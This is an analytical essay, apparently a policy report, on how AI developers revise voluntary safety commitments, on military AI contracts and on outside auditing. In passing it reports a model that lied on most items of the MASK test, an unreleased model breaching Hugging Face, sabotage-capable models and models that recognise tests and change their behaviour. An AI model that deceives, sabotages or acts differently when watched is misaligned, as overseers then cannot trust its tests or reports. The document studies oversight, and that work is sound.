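
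Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such clause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Of the recommendations, Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A promise to delay survives in an appendix, for two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
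- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Most people worry about that situation, and Anthropic has not promised to delay in it. In later versions, the company states that it may pause anyway, and in version 3.4 that it would "strongly consider" doing so. It did delay training its next model in late 2026, as Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but it still has not committed to pausing in such a race.

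Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone. As an example of the last problem, it cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". In a blunter statement to the press, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition".

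Observers disagree about whether this broke a promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did, and that some now regard all such promises as worthless. In Anthropic's defence, the policy always had an escape clause, though it became broader. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) envisaged loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. By May 2025, a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if any rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

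A careful reader of the footnotes therefore had some warning. But in February 2026 Anthropic changed the rule instead of invoking the footnote, using an amendment procedure that the policy had always contained. It made the change in advance, writing that the situation it feared, in which responsible developers stop while others carry on, had not yet arisen. So it probably complied with its policy as written, but people who had relied on the promise to pause could no longer count on it.

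### Moving thresholds

A company can also keep a rule but redefine what triggers it. Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research shows how much these definitions matter.

In 2025 the policy had two thresholds of this kind. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached it. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped that threshold and added one for models in a position to carry out serious sabotage, which served part of the same purpose.

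The company kept the higher threshold but changed it. A model reaches it by compressing two years of AI progress into one, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. The 2025 policy broke that yearly pace into about 4.2-fold growth in training compute, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms, and a 3-fold gain from improvements made after training. These multiply to about 35-fold a year, so two years' progress in one would be 35 × 35, or very roughly 1,000-fold.

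In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold meant a doubling in the overall rate of progress, not in researchers' productivity. It revised the threshold again in July. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model does not cross the threshold if progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools have made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. For example, if progress from other sources halved and AI tools doubled the total back to its earlier rate, AI would account for half of all progress, but the model would not cross the threshold.

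Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved hard to define. The definition itself is sensible, but the same threshold determines when a heavily redacted risk report must go to an outside reviewer and when the appendix's promises to delay apply, so a narrower definition postpones both.

Anthropic's change log and the policy texts show several smaller changes.

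| Date | Before | After | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full round of tests every three months | Tests after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of other improvements | The short cycle favoured frequent tests over good ones |
| March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level by the time models reach the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups |
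| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It need not stop any sophisticated or state-compromised insider | The threats that ASL-3 addresses depend little on employees stealing models |
| February 2026 | Publish a new version before it takes effect | Publish it before or on the day it takes effect | None in the announcement |
| July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see unredacted risk reports | At least 200 employees see them, and the others see lightly redacted copies | The company has grown, and some details are highly sensitive |

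The reasons for these changes are mostly respectable, but the timing is sometimes awkward. Anthropic relaxed the rule on insiders in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model. Even if the old rule was pointless, an outsider can't easily tell whether the company relaxed it for that reason or to avoid breaking it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded models from low to critical risk. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI said it would not release any model above "medium". The second version, dated 15 April 2025, removed the low and medium grades and concentrated on whether a model reaches "high" or "critical", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI can now release a model with high capability if it judges that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI explained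 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted a sharper focus on the most important risks, and that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards.

The new version also had a rival-matching clause, which Fortune describes as allowing OpenAI to release even a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks in the wider world had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make the clause narrower than it sounds, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

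Another rewrite began in August 2026, when OpenAI announced it would revise its safety rules. It had found that an upcoming system, Astra, may have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks, and a different unreleased model had breached Hugging Face (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). It is uncomfortable that a company is redrafting its most important threshold just as one of its models may have reached it, even though a serious incident is a good reason to revise a safety policy and the result may well be stricter.

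Google DeepMind had earlier changed its Frontier Safety Framework in the same direction. In the first version, from May 2024, Google said that if a model reached a warning threshold before protections were ready, it would pause development or deployment, or add other measures to keep the model below the danger level. In the February 2025 version, Google presented its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Its stated reason was that the protections would protect society only if all the relevant developers had them. Google is one of four companies that the AI Safety Index found had weakened their pledges to pause.

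### Disputed promises

Companies sometimes leave a promise in place and disagree with outsiders about whether they kept it. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people, and it set up a "Superalignment" team to do the work. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and according to press reports OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for it. OpenAI responded that it was integrating the work into its other research.

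The pledge looks broken, but the wording makes this hard to prove. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI set no yearly minimum. It also never published the total needed to calculate the 20%.

Under the White House commitments, Google had promised to publish reports on significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said the March release was experimental. The company could therefore postpone its promised report by labelling a release experimental, even though the public was already using the model.

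xAI had promised in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025. What it published that month was a draft consisting largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came in August, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on tracking by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The August text had an unusually clear rule: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI replied that the rule did not apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

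Two cases from February 2026 also depended on interpretation. In one, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as "high" for cybersecurity, which under its framework seemed to require safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule only for models that can also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

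Google had committed to new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the earlier model's evaluations applied, and later added that its further tests had confirmed the update was safe to launch. Gallagher suspects from the timing that the update ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out with its own model card a week later. Even if that is wrong, a jump of 53 points looks material on any ordinary reading.

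A company that interprets its own rules can change what they require without changing the text. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, if the text was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of its chief executive or of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, and clarify the wording in the next update.

### Why a revisable promise is weak

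A promise is useful to other people if they can plan around it. An engineer might join a company because it has promised to pause development if its models cross a certain threshold, and a legislator might delay a law for the same reason. The promise doesn't constrain the company while its models are weak. The company has the most reason to cancel it when a model crosses the threshold and it would actually have to pause. If it is free to cancel then, everyone who relied on the promise was relying on a forecast of the company's future intentions.

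Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors would not pay for enormous training runs and then tolerate promises that reduce the returns.

There are several replies, and they justify different amounts of revision. One is that the early thresholds were guesses, and Anthropic's experience with biological risk supports this. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The trial's results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

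This is a good argument for redrawing thresholds, but a weaker one for removing what happens when a model crosses one. When it was unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, at what it calls reasonable cost, so the old rule could work without certainty.

Fixed rules can also require useless work. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed where it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and said the delay had improved the tests. Some tests did not establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for, because no available technique could do so with confidence. It seems silly to hold a company to rules like these, and few critics would want to. But these rules concern testing methods, and Anthropic could change them without changing its promise to pause.

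Only the argument about competitors really supports dropping that promise. Anthropic argued in version 3.0 that if a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. This could be right, but it depends on how quickly rivals would overtake and whether a public halt would prompt governments or other companies to act. Anthropic offers little evidence on either. Competitors also existed in 2023, so if the promise always depended on their behaviour, Anthropic could have said so then, though it would have received less credit for the promise.

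Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has made a subtler case for the change. Gallagher reports him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting otherwise could force a ruinous slowdown. He does not think Anthropic gave in to this pressure. But if he is right about it, a strict promise can distort the evidence that outsiders need to check it, and a company with a weaker promise may be more candid about how dangerous its models are. This drawback of strict promises is also a reason to let someone other than the company decide whether a model has the relevant capabilities.

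Rival-matching clauses, in which a company agrees to stop if its rivals do, might still work if companies could check on each other. Anthropic's version requires "strong evidence" about its competitors' safety measures, but the company concedes that it will often lack this information. If every developer waits for proof about the others and none can supply it, the clauses don't require anyone to stop.

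Promises that companies can revise have still done some good, because a promise can change what a company builds before the company abandons it. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025.

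### Passing an audit of the wrong text

Suppose an engineer joined Anthropic in June 2025 because of its promise to pause, and in March 2026 a model in training turned out to need protections the company did not yet have. Under the 2025 text, training should stop, but under the 2026 text it may continue unless Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its serious competitors can show that they are safe.

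An auditor who arrived in April would compare the company's conduct with the policy in force, find that training had continued, and correctly report no violation. Nobody has lied, and the auditor might have had access to every file, but the engineer has still lost the commitment that mattered. Anthropic promises a third-party review of its compliance about once a year, but both versions of the policy limit it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the review would not check whether the procedures used to be stronger.

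Having more than one policy document adds to the problem. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for laws that require developers to follow their published rules, and OpenAI produced one in May 2026 (OpenAI (2026)). Gallagher argues that Anthropic's framework is much thinner than its voluntary policy, so the company could satisfy an audit of the framework while rewriting the policy.

### Making promises harder to change

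A notice period is the simplest remedy. Anthropic currently allows itself to publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. Ninety days' notice would give staff, customers and governments time to object, and would stop a company from loosening a rule as soon as the rule becomes inconvenient. Changes that make the policy stricter could take effect at once. The notice rule would also have to cover changes to itself, or the company could delete it first and then change the rest without warning.

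Published change logs already exist, and Anthropic's is fairly good. It gives dates and reasons, with marked-up copies for most of the recent versions. But its page lists no marked-up copy for version 3.0, the version for which readers most needed one. A log also reflects the company's own view of which changes are significant. Anthropic, for example, called its April changes to the research threshold and the wording on pauses "mostly clarificatory".

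Logs are most useful when promises are specific. Version 3.0 introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic describes as public but not binding. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of defeating the company's own safeguards that was at least as good as the combined efforts of its bug-bounty participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and records that the company finished on 6 October 2026. An outsider can check this kind of goal far more easily than the old promise to pause, though much less depends on it.

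Board approval has a poor record as a safeguard here. Anthropic's policy required its board to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body set up to look after the company's mission. Version 3.0 of the policy passed under those rules. A board can stop a careless or hasty edit, but its members also have to consider how a pause would affect the business.

Outside consent would be a much stronger check. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to approve its choice of external reviewers, but it still only consults the Trust on changes to the policy itself. Requiring the Trust's agreement before the company weakens a safeguard would be a modest extension. Gallagher would go further and take the drafting away from the companies, as in American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. The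 main objection, which she attributes to the policy writer Dean Ball, is that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. This objection is stronger against detailed rules in a statute than against a specialist body that can revise its standards often but gains nothing from relaxing them.

A less demanding measure would let companies rewrite their frameworks but require them, for a year after each change, to report how their models would have fared under the old version as well as the new one. If Anthropic had done this in 2026, readers would know whether any of its models had crossed a threshold at which the earlier policy required a halt. Contracts offer stronger protection, since one party normally can't change the terms without the other's consent.

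## What do contract terms guarantee?

A contract is harder to rewrite than a safety policy, but the people it should protect usually aren't parties to it and can't sue over it.

In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to write limits on military AI into agreements with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The limits sounded almost identical, but the department blacklisted Anthropic and signed with OpenAI. Much of the difference between the two cases was in how the limits were worded.

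### Anthropic's two red lines

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, which were the company's two red lines, or uses that a developer says it will never allow. Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed.

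In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls such a term highly unusual. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines.

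It objected to Claude's use in autonomous warfare because it thought the model was not yet reliable enough, an objection that might lapse as models improve. On surveillance, it argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If that is right, a promise to stay within the law offers little protection.

The Pentagon had a reasonable case too. An elected government, unlike a software company, answers to voters for how it fights. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeals court. It argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

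Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, also raised a practical worry. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Few commanders would accept that. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had since told the department that the company did not object to it.

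On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors from doing any business with the company.

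Anthropic refused even though it feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, which is good evidence that it meant what it said about its red lines. But the refusal does not show that the department had respected them. According to the Northern District of California, the red lines were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see the department's prompts or the risk scores that a monitor in the government version of Claude gave them, so it might never have found out if the military had used Claude for mass surveillance.

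### What OpenAI's clauses permit

OpenAI reached its own agreement within hours of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The page reproduces several clauses of the contract but not the whole document. OpenAI added two more clauses on 2 March, and the page records no release since then.

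The first published clause allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". By default, then, the department may do anything that no law or other clause forbids. That includes uses Congress has not yet regulated, which was Anthropic's complaint about surveillance. The department's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, and in a classified programme they may be the only lawyers who consider the question. "Operational requirements" hardly limits the department, because the department decides what they are.

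The other clauses are supposed to make the red lines exceptions to that permission. All three are absolute in the announcement but conditional in the contract.

| Red line as announced | Condition in the February contract text | A use it could leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No directing autonomous weapons | The ban applies where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and only to "independently" directing them | A weapon for which no rule requires human control, or a model that selects targets while other software controls the weapon |
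| No high-stakes automated decisions | The ban covers decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker" | A score or watch list that no rule obliges a person to approve |
| No mass domestic surveillance | The ban covers "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Large-scale monitoring under some constraint, or monitoring of purchased data that the department does not regard as private |

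The department is again the first to interpret each condition, and it also writes the "Department policy" itself. If Hegseth rewrote the policy on human control of weapons, the ban might cover less without any change to the contract.

OpenAI says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes can't loosen it. The published clauses only partly support this. One cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests a fixed version. But "Department policy" and "applicable DoD directives" have no date, and the years attached to the surveillance statutes are just part of their names. Other parts of the contract may fix the versions of the rest, but the department could still change how it interprets the same text.

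Tillipman (2026), a specialist in procurement law, considers this the main difference between the two companies. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, she writes that Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, whereas OpenAI defined similar limits by reference to rules that the government interprets. Anthropic's wording would have given the company a stronger basis for objecting to a lawful use, although the parties could still have disagreed about when surveillance becomes "mass".

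### The March amendment

The announcement went badly for OpenAI. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of the App Store. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the deal had been "rushed", and on 2 March he announced new wording.

Under the first new clause, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". The second records the department's understanding that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This improves on the February text, which did not mention purchased data, such as phone locations from a broker.

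"Consistent with applicable laws" has two possible meanings. It may simply mean that the ban fits with existing law, in which case the ban applies independently of that law. Or it may limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. Then the clause would not stop the department from monitoring an American under a court order that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows, or under any looser interpretation of the law that government lawyers adopted later. Tillipman thinks the rest of the published language supports the second meaning. The department would choose which meaning to apply, and OpenAI could only dispute the choice afterwards.

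The word "intentionally" creates a different gap. An analyst could give the model phone records, ask it to map everyone in contact with a foreign arms dealer, and get back detailed profiles of 4,000 Americans. Because the analyst was investigating the dealer and had no plan to watch Americans, the department could say that no intentional domestic surveillance took place, though those 4,000 people would be in much the same position as if it had. The published text does not define "domestic surveillance", and "deliberate" in the second clause has the same weakness. A definition that covered foreseeable by-products would fix most of this, as would a rule for handling such profiles.

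OpenAI also reports that the department "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. This is the clearest limit, because it depends only on whether an agency has an account. But neither clause that OpenAI quotes includes the affirmation, so outsiders can't tell whether it binds the department.

The amendment also shows how easily a contract can change when both sides want it to. Public pressure made the terms stricter within days. The two parties could loosen them just as quickly, and nothing in the published terms requires them to announce the change.

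### What happens after a breach

If OpenAI discovers a use that it believes the contract forbids, its options depend on the kind of contract it signed. When it announced the deal, OpenAI did not say which kind that was.

Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for buying things. A dispute under those rules usually runs as follows:

1. The company objects, but must normally keep performing the contract while the dispute continues.
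2. It pursues a claim under the Contract Disputes Act.
3. A decision comes months or years after the disputed use.
4. If the company wins, it usually receives money.

This works tolerably well for a builder whose customer changed the plans halfway through, but poorly for surveillance. OpenAI would have lost little money, so it is hard to see what the government would owe it, and the people in the analyst's 4,000 profiles have no claim under a contract they didn't sign. Unlike an ordinary customer, the government can also order changes to the work and end the contract for its own convenience.

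The deal may instead be an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from the standard procurement rules. Anthropic's $200 million agreement was of this type, and Tillipman writes that much of the reporting suggests other military AI deals are too. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to these agreements, so the parties can copy its procedures, write better ones or include none. A developer could in principle use this freedom to negotiate a right to suspend a disputed use until a neutral person rules on it. OpenAI has not published any such term.

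A developer may not deal with the military directly. Claude reached classified networks through Maven Smart System, a product of the defence contractor Palantir. In such cases, the limits on use may depend partly on a commercial agreement between the developer and the contractor, which has its own remedies.

When asked what would happen if the government violated the terms, OpenAI said that it could terminate the contract, "as with any contract", and that it did not expect to need to. It mentioned no other remedy. Termination would come too late to prevent the use that prompted it. It would also end every harmless use in response to one bad one, and whether that use violated the terms might depend on a debatable reading of "intentionally". The military could then turn to a competitor. Altman told his staff that at least one other company, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively offer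 to do whatever the department wanted.

The government might not let the developer leave, either. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. This dependence led to a threat to compel Anthropic, although it ought to give a supplier bargaining power.

Tillipman concludes that procurement was never designed to settle questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that Congress and the courts should settle them. That seems right, especially on surveillance, because a statute can give rights to the people under surveillance. Developers still have reason to negotiate limits in the meantime. The Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes apply whatever a contract says, so even a weak clause adds something to them.

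### Can anyone verify the red lines?

In response to doubts about the wording, OpenAI says it does not rely on wording alone. It deploys the model only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone. It runs the safety stack (the filters, monitoring and access limits around the deployed model), which includes classifiers that flag or block particular kinds of request. OpenAI can update these classifiers as it learns. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are also involved. OpenAI wrote that the arrangement lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed".

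OpenAI's safety stack is a substantial advantage over Anthropic's position, and Tillipman accepts that it may be the most meaningful protection in the deal. A filter can stop a forbidden request when someone makes it, while a contract claim can only come after the violation. OpenAI's prohibitions are looser than Anthropic's were, but OpenAI can see at least some of what the customer does, whereas Anthropic could see none of it.

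It is unclear how much prohibited use OpenAI could detect. A classifier might recognise a request to track a named American, but it would have trouble telling whether a list of coordinates goes to a human commander or straight to a weapon, or whether the people in an unlabelled data set are American. OpenAI is confident about autonomous weapons because it believes they would need a model on board. That is probably true of a drone that must operate without a radio link, but a weapon with a reliable connection could presumably take instructions from a model in the cloud.

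The published clauses also do not settle what happens if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. OpenAI can point to its "full discretion" over the stack, and the department can point to "all lawful purposes". Hegseth would probably favour the department's argument, since he told it in a January memo to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Altman has said he hopes the government will want OpenAI's models "even if our safety stack annoys them". That depends on the government's tolerance, which may not last if a competitor's model is as good and less annoying.

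OpenAI can verify to some extent whether the department has kept its promise not to use the system in certain ways, because OpenAI is outside the department and has logs that the department does not fully control. But OpenAI also promised the public that nobody would use its technology to cross the three red lines. The evidence about that promise belongs to OpenAI and its customer, so "independently" means only that OpenAI does not have to take the customer's word.

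OpenAI can say publicly that the red lines have been respected, but the records behind that claim will presumably be classified, and its cleared engineers could not legally describe them. OpenAI would also have a reason not to report a violation, because doing so would mean accusing an important customer and admitting that its own safeguards had failed. A congressional committee, an inspector general or an auditor with the right clearance could check the records without making them public, but the published terms do not provide for such a check. The terms mention a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and officials, but its purpose is discussion.

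### When control over a model becomes a security risk

The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. It won in California on 27 August 2026 but lost in the D.C. Circuit on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
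|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add a malicious function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage, add a malicious function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
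| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The California case went badly for the government on the facts. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The government then argued that a future version might arrive "poisoned", but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here". The regulations called for a risk assessment from the department's intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was running the negotiations, had supplied it himself.

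The federal court for the Northern District of California held that section 3252 targets covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. It found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. It also stressed that the department remains free to buy AI from another company.

The 2018 law is broader, and the appeals court's reading of it matters to every developer. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped government users from completing tasks more than once. In one case described in the California record, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The judges replied that it shapes each new version through training,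 and that the military can't use old versions forever. They accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The premise is sound, because a developer decides much of what its model will refuse and a customer can't inspect the model well enough to rule out surprises. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing in May, "This is a fundamental black box." The public has trouble checking developers' safety promises for much the same reason.

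But the argument applies to every company that trains a model, and to OpenAI more than most. Anthropic could not change a deployed copy of Claude, whereas OpenAI can update its classifiers while the military is using the system. A classifier that blocks a lawful military request arguably manipulates the product to "deny" its function, which is the kind of risk the 2018 law describes. OpenAI's control over its classifiers makes its red lines partly enforceable, but it could also become a reason to exclude the company.

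The department would still have to determine that exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but this may not be difficult. In Anthropic's case, the majority allowed the secretary to make "a clean break" without a detailed inquiry into each use of Claude. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She read "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, and thought Congress had not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, similarly complained of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

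The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts did disagree about motive, since one found retaliation for speech and the other found a dispute over a contract term.

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the full court to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit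 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). In August Axios reported that the government was expected to appeal against the California ruling.

A final victory would clear Anthropic's name and let contractors use Claude in military work again, but it would not require the department to accept the two red lines.

### A contract with a referee

Commercial contracts sometimes require a third party to verify a developer's claims. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft had long depended on whether OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed the claim, and some of Microsoft's rights to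 OpenAI's research would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

Both companies had a lot of money at stake, on opposite sides, so neither had reason to accept the other's word. The military agreement lacks that pressure because neither OpenAI nor the department needed a referee to protect its own interests, and the people with the most to lose from domestic surveillance took no part in the negotiations.

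In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI revised their deal so that OpenAI's payments would run until 2030 whatever its technology achieved, subject to a cap. This removed the expert panel's main purpose before it had publicly verified anything. Both companies preferred a fixed date to an expert judgement about AGI, and they didn't need anyone else's agreement because they were the only parties to the contract.

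## What can auditors with inside access confirm?

The expert panel that Microsoft and OpenAI planned would have needed to see unpublished results to rule on AGI. Checking a safety commitment usually takes the same kind of access, because most of the evidence is inside the company. The Accord's six companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. How much those evaluators can confirm depends first on the job they have taken on.

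### Testing, reviewing and auditing

Outside testers give a model tasks and record what it does. The results show what one version of the model can do under test conditions, but very little about how the company behaves. Until recently, outsiders usually tested the final checkpoint, the version saved at the end of training, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a lab that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, thinks this is far too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to work inside AI companies, but its point about timing seems right.

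A compliance reviewer checks whether staff followed the company's own safety framework. Anthropic's yearly third-party review works this way. The reviewer can catch a skipped test or a late report but does not evaluate the rules themselves, including any that the company has recently loosened.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest proposal for auditing a whole organisation, including its models, the computers they run on and the people who make the decisions. It defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Under this proposal, the audit should cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

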